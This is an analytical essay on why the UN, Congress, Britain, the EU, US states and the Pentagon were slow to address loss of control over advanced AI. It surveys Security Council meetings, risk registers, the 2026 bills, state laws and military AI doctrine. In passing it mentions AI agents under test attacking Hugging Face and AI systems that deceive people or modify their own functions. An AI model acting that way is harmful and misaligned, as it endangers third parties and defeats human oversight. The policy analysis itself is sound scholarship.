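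The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. It makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The Panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for an international body that collects incidents. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. The Security Council, which is responsible for collective security in the UN, met to discuss AI two days later.

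### Why many governments put development first

Most UN members build no advanced AI, and many have poor electricity supplies and too few doctors. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied how African governments present AI. They classified by hand 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten states and the African Union had issued since 2023, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union.

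All 14 strategies strongly emphasised development. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the general mood in 2026 when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two strategies, those of Nigeria and Morocco, and as low in six. When governments discussed safety, they usually meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs, and gave little attention to increasingly capable systems or the concentration of power.

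African states hold 54 of the General Assembly's 193 votes, so their priorities matter to anyone who needs a majority. Those priorities are understandable, because a country with no leading AI company can't make anyone build AI more safely and gains little from diplomatic efforts to do so. But it may well get a training programme or a data centre out of a resolution on development. Officials can also deal with deepfakes or privacy violations through regulators they already have, and these harms have identifiable victims who complain.

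Iluobe and Selvan think scarce resources are only part of the explanation, because some of AI's harms have already reached Africa and technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities. The first point applies mostly to present harms. The argument from scarce resources still has force for loss of control, which few African governments could do much to prevent.

The study's ratings are the judgements of two people. How a government writes about AI also doesn't show how it would vote on a proposal to study loss of control. The sample probably overstates the continent's attention to safety, since most African states have no AI strategy.

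Both leading AI powers have used the language of development at the UN. The United States tied its 2024 resolution to the 2030 goals, and China's ambassador did the same two years later in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). A sponsor who wants many supporters has good reason to do this, but it makes the UN's work on AI mostly about spreading the technology.

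### The Security Council and the dispute over global governance

The presidency of the Security Council passes to a different member each month, and that member can call a meeting on a subject it cares about and propose the speakers. AI therefore came before the Council in a different form each time:

| Meeting | Convened by | Outside experts who spoke | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Britain | Jack Clark of Anthropic, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
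| December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun of Meta, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford | AI and the maintenance of peace and security |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi of Stanford | Civilian and military AI, and the Council's possible role |
| September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Safety risks from increasingly capable AI |

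One of the two experts at the Council's December 2024 meeting was LeCun, a prominent sceptic about extinction risk from AI. Britain's deputy ambassador thanked both speakers for their "insightful briefings" and praised American leadership on AI governance (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). The 2025 meeting was broader, but the aims the United Nations published for it still included considering what role, if any, the Council might play.

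In September 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Not all 128 speeches were about loss of control, since speakers also raised accountability and fair access. But Guterres named "runaway AI" as one of three existential threats and asked governments to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risk.

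The Council's meeting on 23 September was its first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject fell within the Council's powers because AI spreads knowledge that people can use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This argument is about misuse, and it shows how a sponsor may have to present a new danger as a familiar one to get it onto the agenda.

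The invited speakers made fairly modest requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to verify what AI systems can do. Altman also said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

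The United States objected. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that worries about control were no reason to pause development. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

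ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the replies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the companies' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community "must now regulate AI". China called for shared global governance, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, insisted that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology and warned against cliques that force others to take sides.

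The American objection rests on more than self-interest. A global body would give governments that censor their own citizens a say over AI, and rules negotiated by nearly 200 states would be hard to correct if they turned out to be wrong. But these are arguments against letting the UN limit AI, and Bengio and the executives had mostly asked for a way to share information. The US government evidently saw some value in that, because it had made a narrow deal with China, outside the UN, on AI incidents.

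China also gives up little by supporting the UN. It has called the organisation the main channel for AI governance, but nothing Fu asked for on 23 September would have limited what a Chinese company could build. The meeting was a briefing and placed no duty on anyone.

### Why states did not ask sooner

The Panel published its assessment about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Two years earlier, the UN had no scientific body responsible for producing one. This is the best evidence for the mandate explanation, although other things also helped the Panel move quickly. Its co-chair had been warning about loss of control since 2023, the companies had disclosed what happened, and METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had already investigated.

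Mandates can explain the silence of ordinary UN staff much better than the silence of the people at the top, who needed nobody's permission to raise the subject. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace and security. Guterres campaigned against autonomous weapons from 2018, but neither he nor his predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, made loss of control a theme before 2023. The Council also has wide discretion. It declared the Ebola epidemic a threat to peace and security in 2014, and it needed no new powers to hold its meeting on AI in 2026.

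Member states write the mandates, so they could have asked for a study at any time. They can act fast when a technology alarms them, as they did in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima. They have also given the UN work on dangers that are very unlikely in any given year. Boyd and Wilson mention its efforts on near-Earth objects such as asteroids. That mandate may have been easier to obtain because no government has an asteroid industry to protect.

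States didn't ask about AI partly because few people told them what to ask for. A report by the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), which Bostrom directed, urged governments to build international support for reducing existential risk. Its other main recommendations were about research on climate engineering and exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics, and none was specifically about AI. A diplomat looking in it for a resolution to sponsor would have found better-developed proposals on other subjects.

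The governments that did become worried also had alternatives to the UN. When Britain wanted international action in 2023, it used its month as president of the Security Council to hold one meeting, but it invited a smaller group of countries to Bletchley for the summit and the scientific report. That was quicker and let Britain choose the guests, though it left out most of the world. Governments that could get what they wanted elsewhere had less reason to pursue a UN mandate.

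Mandates can explain only part of the delay. Three years passed between the Council's first meeting on AI and the Panel's first report, and UN procedure accounts for a good part of that time. But in the 23 years between Bill Joy's essay and that meeting, no government seems to have proposed a UN study of loss of control, so procedure doesn't seem to have caused the earlier delay.

Waiting probably made the mandate harder to get. The UN official whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed said that people can rarely make a difference once "political positions have already crystallised". When Bostrom and Tegmark spoke in New York in 2015, no major power had a position on superintelligence, and a small study might have passed with little argument. By September 2025 Kratsios was telling the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios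 On AI*.

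## The view that short horizons and divided responsibility held legislatures back

The usual explanation for legislatures' slowness is that elected members gain little from preventing a harm that would fall after their term, and that they split responsibility for AI among committees that rarely act together. Members cannot blame the lack of a mandate, because a national legislature sets its own. It can hold hearings on any subject, fund studies and impose duties on companies.

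### What elections reward

The head of CeSIA writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that "nobody prioritizes a problem they expect to arrive after they've left office". A member of the US House of Representatives, for example, serves a two-year term. Working on a law that would make a disaster 15 years from now less likely takes time and immediately annoys some companies. Even if the law succeeds, voters seldom thank anyone for preventing a disaster.

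Some evidence suggests that voters behave this way. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, although each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. This gives politicians a reason to wait and fund relief afterward, which is a bad plan for a danger that may not allow a second attempt.

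Legislators' horizons are probably longer than a single term, because more than nine in ten House members who seek re-election usually win, and parties outlast their members. Politicians can also get immediate credit for a speech, a hearing or a summit, even when the danger is far away. Short horizons should therefore produce much talk about catastrophic AI risk but few laws, because laws impose costs now.

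### How a risk register can miss a slow danger

The way officials measure risk can give them short horizons too. Many governments keep a register of possible emergencies, scored by likelihood and impact, and use it to decide what to prepare for. The likelihood score depends on how many years ahead the register covers.

Take a 5 percent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over 20 years. The chance that it happens in the first two years is

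1 − 0.95^(2/20) ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5 percent.

The figure is 1.3 percent over five years and 7.4 percent over thirty. If most of the danger lies in the second decade, the two-year figure is close to zero, even though preparing for that danger might take ten years.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a House of Lords committee, criticised the British government's main risk assessment for looking only two years ahead and called for a longer view. The government later extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but kept it at two years for malicious acts. On the scale used in the 2023 National Risk Register, the same risk could score two out of five for likelihood over two years and three over five years.

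The register scores impact as well as likelihood, so an unlikely danger can still be included. But the impact scale stops at "more than 1,000 deaths", so human extinction scores no higher than a flood that kills just over 1,000 people. The register cannot show that a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone in Britain amounts to about 340,000 expected deaths.

The 2023 register gave AI no score. It treated AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a single emergency, and mentioned the dangers of disinformation and lost economic competitiveness. The government published the register in August, three months before it hosted a summit on catastrophic harm from AI.

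### How committees divide the subject

Legislatures do most of their detailed work in committees, each responsible for certain departments or laws. In the US Congress, the Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, which cover advanced chips, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee oversees two large departments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee handles science and technology policy (Tsalidis, *Staffer's Guide to AI Policy*, 2025). Each committee can do useful work on AI without asking whether people might lose control of it, and none of them is specifically responsible for that question.

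Committee members also resist giving up part of a subject, because they would lose influence over it. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to at least 88 committees and subcommittees. It asked Congress to consolidate that oversight, but ten years later the number had risen slightly.

The AI safety bills of 2026 would add to this division. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe four of them, and each puts a different department in charge:

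| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Commerce |
| Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | Energy |
| Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the government order shutdowns | Homeland Security |
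| Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until safety rules exist | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

A different Senate committee oversees each of the three existing departments. But the disagreement over which department to choose is partly about policy. Trahan wanted the work done in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus".

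### Britain

British parliamentarians looked at AI fairly early. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, which said it was too soon for sector-wide rules but that scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social issues should begin at once. It recommended a standing commission on AI. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, which was mostly about data, jobs, skills and accountability. The committee thought general AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. One of its five proposed principles was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

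The government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, published 14 months before ChatGPT, went further. It said in one sentence that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and it promised work with researchers and security officials on catastrophic risks. But most of the document was about making Britain better at building and using AI, and it put no duty on developers.

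The Lords report on extreme risks appeared that December. Members of the Lords are not elected, and the committee included Martin Rees, an astronomer who had written a book about human extinction. The short-horizon view fits the fact that Parliament's longest look ahead came from its unelected chamber. However, elected members of the Commons had reported on AI 18 months earlier, and an elected government wrote the sentence about AGI.

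Britain took its largest step on AI risk in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was far behind in the polls and had to hold an election by January 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that his government nevertheless gave £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. In October 2023, Sunak warned that in the most extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", though he told people not to lose sleep over it.

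A week later 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and declared that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had persuaded the United States and China to sign the same declaration, and he got the credit within weeks. He had also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. A summit and a testing institute suited a politician with a year left better than a contested bill would have. His short horizon did not stop him from acting, though it may help explain the kind of action he chose.

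Labour, which won the 2024 election, had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It had up to five years before the next election and a large majority, which usually lets a British government get its bills through the Commons. One department leads on AI. Short horizons and divided responsibility therefore do little to explain why, as Kraus reports, the government was still delaying its bill in August 2025. By then it had published a plan for AI's economic opportunities.

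### The United States Congress

In 2019 Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman formed the bipartisan Senate AI Caucus. Its web page, *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, lists its aims as competitiveness and ethical standards. Portman took a more unusual step in 2022, when he and Senator Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Congress passed a version of it that December as part of the annual defence bill.

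The act required the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency to estimate the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years, including from emerging technologies. That horizon corrects the fault in a two-year register, and Congress passed the act within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few members can have been thinking about AI. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024, with AI as one of six hazards. Congress had therefore reached the *study* level, at least on paper. Portman had already announced that he would not stand again, so he had no election to worry about, though Peters did.

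The best-known early hearing took place on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of OpenAI that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world".

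The exchange shows that not every hearing on AI counts as attention to catastrophe. But Blumenthal learned, and later co-wrote the bill that would set up tests for loss of control. Altman had proposed a government agency to license powerful models, but by a Senate hearing in 2025 he was suggesting that industry could work out the right standards itself, while Senator Ted Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

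Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to bypass the committees in 2023 by inviting senators to nine forums with outside experts, including one on "doomsday scenarios". Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, think he made a serious mistake by holding the forums in private. In the resulting 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group handed the work back to the committees and urged at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation.

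According to the head of CeSIA, 40 serving members of Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. He counted roughly three who were pushing for safety even when it was somewhat against their own interests. He also says that the total had doubled about every five and a half months since early 2023, but growth must have been slower, because at that rate even three members would have become more than 400. The count covers only public statements and predates the warnings of September 2026.

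### What happened to the bills of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan drafted their bill in April, on the day Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Five months later, dozens of safety proposals had stalled, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Lieu had filed his kill-switch bill after the attack on Hugging Face but could not attract enough support.

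When Jacob Coxon's resignation put catastrophic AI risk on the front pages in September, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, eNCA reported. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance of action before the election was essentially gone. The House did pass one bill that week, which asked state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". The short-horizon view would predict a bill on this subject, because voters receive an electricity bill every month.

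Divided responsibility among committees seems to have been less of an obstacle than this view suggests. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Party leaders decide what reaches the floor, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could "self-police". Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax". Both also argued that limits on AI would help China.

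Members who wanted a law disagreed about what it should contain. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the Obernolte and Trahan bill because it would override state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell opposed replacing those laws with a weak federal standard. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who rejected the word "hoax", wanted industry to design the first rules. Most colleagues thought the Sanders and Casar bill went much too far. It would ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, preferred "a more measured approach".

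Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. More than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg. The question covered both extinction and electricity prices, so the answers don't show how many voters had catastrophe in mind. Still, the result changed what members thought voters might reward. The short electoral horizon had previously discouraged action, but John Hickenlooper used it as a reason to hurry. In a letter to his party's leaders, he wrote that they had "a two-year audition" before the next presidential election and listed AI safety as one of three priorities (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

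On 19 November Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Unlike the Obernolte and Trahan bill, it would leave states free to go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, does not include the full text because the sponsors were still taking advice.

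By early December 2026 none of these proposals had become law. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) recalls that Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Any AI law in 2027 will therefore probably need Republican votes and Trump's consent.

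### The call for a joint select committee

Several senators concluded that Congress needed a new committee before it could write good laws. Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each asked in September for a Senate select committee on AI, and Hickenlooper repeated the idea in November. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, proposed a joint committee of both chambers, arguing that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. "The Senate moves like a glacier," he said (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress made a similar case in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, citing the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

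A committee of this kind would give Congress one place to deal with loss of control, with a permanent staff, but it might not speed up legislation. Hickenlooper wanted his to "complement" the existing committees, which suggests that they would keep their powers. If so, a bill would have to satisfy one more set of members. From 1946 to 1977, Congress went further by letting its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy write nuclear legislation itself, a power hardly any other joint committee has had.

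Van Hollen also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science from 1972 until members defunded it in 1995. Without it, Congress had no technical office of its own to consult when the early warnings about AI appeared. That loss may have mattered more than the number of committees, because a committee without experts can do little about a subject even when it has sole responsibility for it.

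### The state laws

Three states acted while Congress debated. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below extinction, but it gives companies something definite to plan for.

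New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

State legislators have horizons as short as Congress does. New York legislators serve two-year terms in both chambers, and California bars anyone from spending more than 12 years in its legislature. But Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all three states, and no president could veto their bills.

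### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by intended use, so a program that screened job applicants, for example, would face strict requirements, while one that filtered spam would face almost none. This approach works badly for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use, and the original proposal had no separate rules for them.

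France suggested extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models in 2022. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them and proposing voluntary self-regulation instead. Kraus links the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded in the meantime. The compromise reached that December created a special class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

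Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society arising from a model's most advanced capabilities. Its introductory text mentions "unintended issues of control", and the code of practice that followed in 2025 lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess. The duties have applied since August 2025, so the European Union reached the *binding duty* level before California did.

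The act leaves out military and national-security uses. It also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether the act covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, in which the AI agents were under test. This exemption is a serious gap if the most dangerous systems are those companies use internally. According to Parekh, the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, governments have delayed some of the rules for high-risk uses, and the Commission appointed its scientific panel on advanced models only in June 2026.

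### Comparing the legislatures

If short terms were the main obstacle, legislatures with longer terms should have acted first. Their records do not follow that order:

| Legislature | Members' terms | Binding duties on developers of advanced AI, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 5 years | In force since August 2025 |
| California | 2 or 4 years | In force since January 2026 |
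| New York | 2 years | Passed, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | 2 or 4 years | Passed, in force from January 2027 |
| British House of Commons | Up to 5 years | None |
| US Congress | 2 or 6 years | None |

Divided responsibility explains the delay no better than short horizons do. The European Union needs agreement between its Parliament and ministers from 27 countries, on a text that the Commission drafts, yet it was the first to pass a law. Britain, which concentrates power in one cabinet, has not passed one. This pattern is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if divided responsibility held legislatures back, although six cases are too few to settle the matter and the states had the advantage of copying one another.

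Short horizons also cannot explain changes of direction, because horizons hardly change. In 2023 the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies produced a code of conduct that covered tests for "self-replicating" models. Their 2025 statement on AI, as Kraus points out, does not contain the word "safety". At the Paris summit that February, the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without passing a federal one, until the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1.

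Kraus attributes the retreat mainly to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry pressure and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Some of it, including France's reversal, began before Trump's election. In some places language changed more than practice; the renamed British institute, for example, kept testing advanced models. Elections were no closer in 2025 than in 2023, and governments with the same terms of office behaved quite differently.

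Politicians' beliefs explain more than short horizons or divided responsibility do. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that warnings from people inside the laboratories deserved to be taken seriously, and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". According to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026), however, he was more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and said that the "logical loops" needed to make AI an existential question were "quite significant and severe". Narayan already had a seat in the cabinet and three years of test results from his own government's institute, so a longer term or better-organised committees would not have changed his mind.

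## The view that rivalry came first, and the record of the armed forces

Armed forces should be better than legislatures at preparing for a distant danger, because they plan weapons decades ahead, give orders through one chain of command and train for wars they hope never to fight. On the view that rivalry came first, they neglected catastrophic AI risk because they feared an enemy getting ahead in AI more than losing control of the technology.

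### Why a danger without an enemy is easy to miss

Defence planners normally ask who might attack, with what and why. These questions work well for a missile, but when planners ask them about AI, they end up studying what China could do with the technology and how to do it first. An AI system that escapes its operators has no government behind it, so no country desk at an intelligence agency covers it, and nobody can deter it by threatening to retaliate. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

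Fear of an enemy also changes how officers see precautions. A year of testing makes an accident less likely, but an officer who mainly worries about falling behind sees it as a year for the enemy to catch up.

The political scientist Nathan Sears turned this into a general account of why great powers fail to protect humanity. He started from securitisation theory, which holds that people create security issues by persuasion. Someone with authority declares that something threatens survival, and if the audience agrees, it will accept measures it would normally reject. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies his work to AI, gives the example of a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody expects the neighbouring country to bomb the power station, but if a missile killed five of its people, bombing the launch site would become a real possibility.

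*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces the summary of his dissertation, in which he asked why such persuasion so often fails when the danger is to everyone. No world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers, whose leaders hear competing accounts of a dangerous technology. One is that it threatens all of humanity and states should restrain themselves together, and the other is that the threat is a rival who gets it first. Sears thought the result depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had the most influence, and what leaders believed about the threat.

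His clearest case is atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control it, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up the bombs first. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Sears did not think failure was inevitable. His ten cases include some that *Against Aschenbrenner* counts as at least partial successes, such as the ozone hole and biological weapons. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are more pessimistic in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judging that every attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a security threat to all humanity has failed so far. They look for the cause in how people think about time.

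The theory is hard to test because a researcher who decides which account won by looking at what governments did cannot then use that account to explain those actions. Documents written before the decisions are better evidence, and the American armed forces have published many of them.

### The American record from 2012 to 2022

The Pentagon's first rules on autonomy were about accidents. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries, which can identify and fire at targets largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Pentagon issued the rules, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, a year before governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. One of the directive's stated aims was to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The possible causes it listed included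 software errors and unexpected battlefield situations as well as enemy interference.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person approving every shot. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 and added its ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

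General AI got a different reception. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, wrote in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. The report found no sign of a revolution in AGI to match the one in deep learning, and judged that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to the department. It quoted the 2016 Stanford panel in support, so it was not a separate expert verdict.

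JASON did recognise part of the problem. It warned that deep learning was weak on reliability and verification, that its failures were hard to foresee, and that the Pentagon would have to test systems well outside their expected behaviour. But it treated this separately from the question of AI systems with goals of their own. It said existing weapons, such as a South Korean sentry robot that can demand a password and shoot, were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. That view was reasonable in 2017, but JASON did not consider what would happen if one system both pursued goals and failed unpredictably.

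The report also supports the view that rivalry came first. It described AI as the key to the "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to gain a technological advantage over major rivals, and said that if AGI advanced, its importance to the department was self-evident. JASON therefore accepted that AGI might be useful to the military, even though it dismissed the possible danger.

Danzig's report came out 16 months later. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek technological superiority, but argued that superiority does not guarantee security. New technologies spread quickly to other countries, some of which take less care, and complex systems interact in ways nobody planned. He expected that "on a number of occasions" the American national security establishment would "lose control of what it creates". He also thought that keeping humans "in the loop" had little benefit and would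 have less over time, a view that casts doubt on the main safeguard in the Pentagon's directive.

Danzig recommended designing systems so that people could recover when they failed, planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and working with opponents to help them avoid accidents too. He had run the US Navy, and CNAS, the Washington think tank that published his report, launched it with a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from two government research agencies. If the Pentagon ignored the argument, it is very unlikely to have done so because the argument came from outsiders.

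The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, was more influential. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice-chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who had promoted the Third Offset. The commission opened its final report, published in March 2021, by warning that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and for non-defence research spending of $32 billion a year, a figure that also appeared in the Senate's 2024 AI roadmap.

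The commission also wanted much better testing, talks with China and Russia about crises that AI might worsen, and a promise from both countries and the United States that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would keep to one.

Despite Danzig's warning, a December 2022 commentary from his own think tank argued that the best way to deter a great-power war was for the American military to "restore its technological superiority" (CNAS, 2022).

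### The AGI committee and the drone command

Congress put AGI into the annual defence act for 2026. The original Senate bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to Congress Docket's *S. 2604*. The act, which became law on 18 December 2025, renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI among its duties. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs must lead it and, by 31 January 2027, send Congress a forecast of how AI might lead to AGI, a policy for managing the risks, safeguards to keep humans making the decisions, and an assessment of what adversaries are doing.

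On paper, this is the strongest commitment to study AGI that any armed forces have published. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act provides no staff or budget and requires only one meeting every three months, so the committee may meet three or four times before its report is due. The deadline for setting it up was 1 April 2026. By the end of June there was no public sign that it existed, though the Pentagon was not obliged to announce it. When Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing in March, he suggested topics about competition with China.

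Three weeks after the act became law, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth sent commanders a new AI strategy. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his central argument that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here could mean making AI systems pursue the right goals or just getting Pentagon offices to agree, but either way he considered delay the greater risk. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks".

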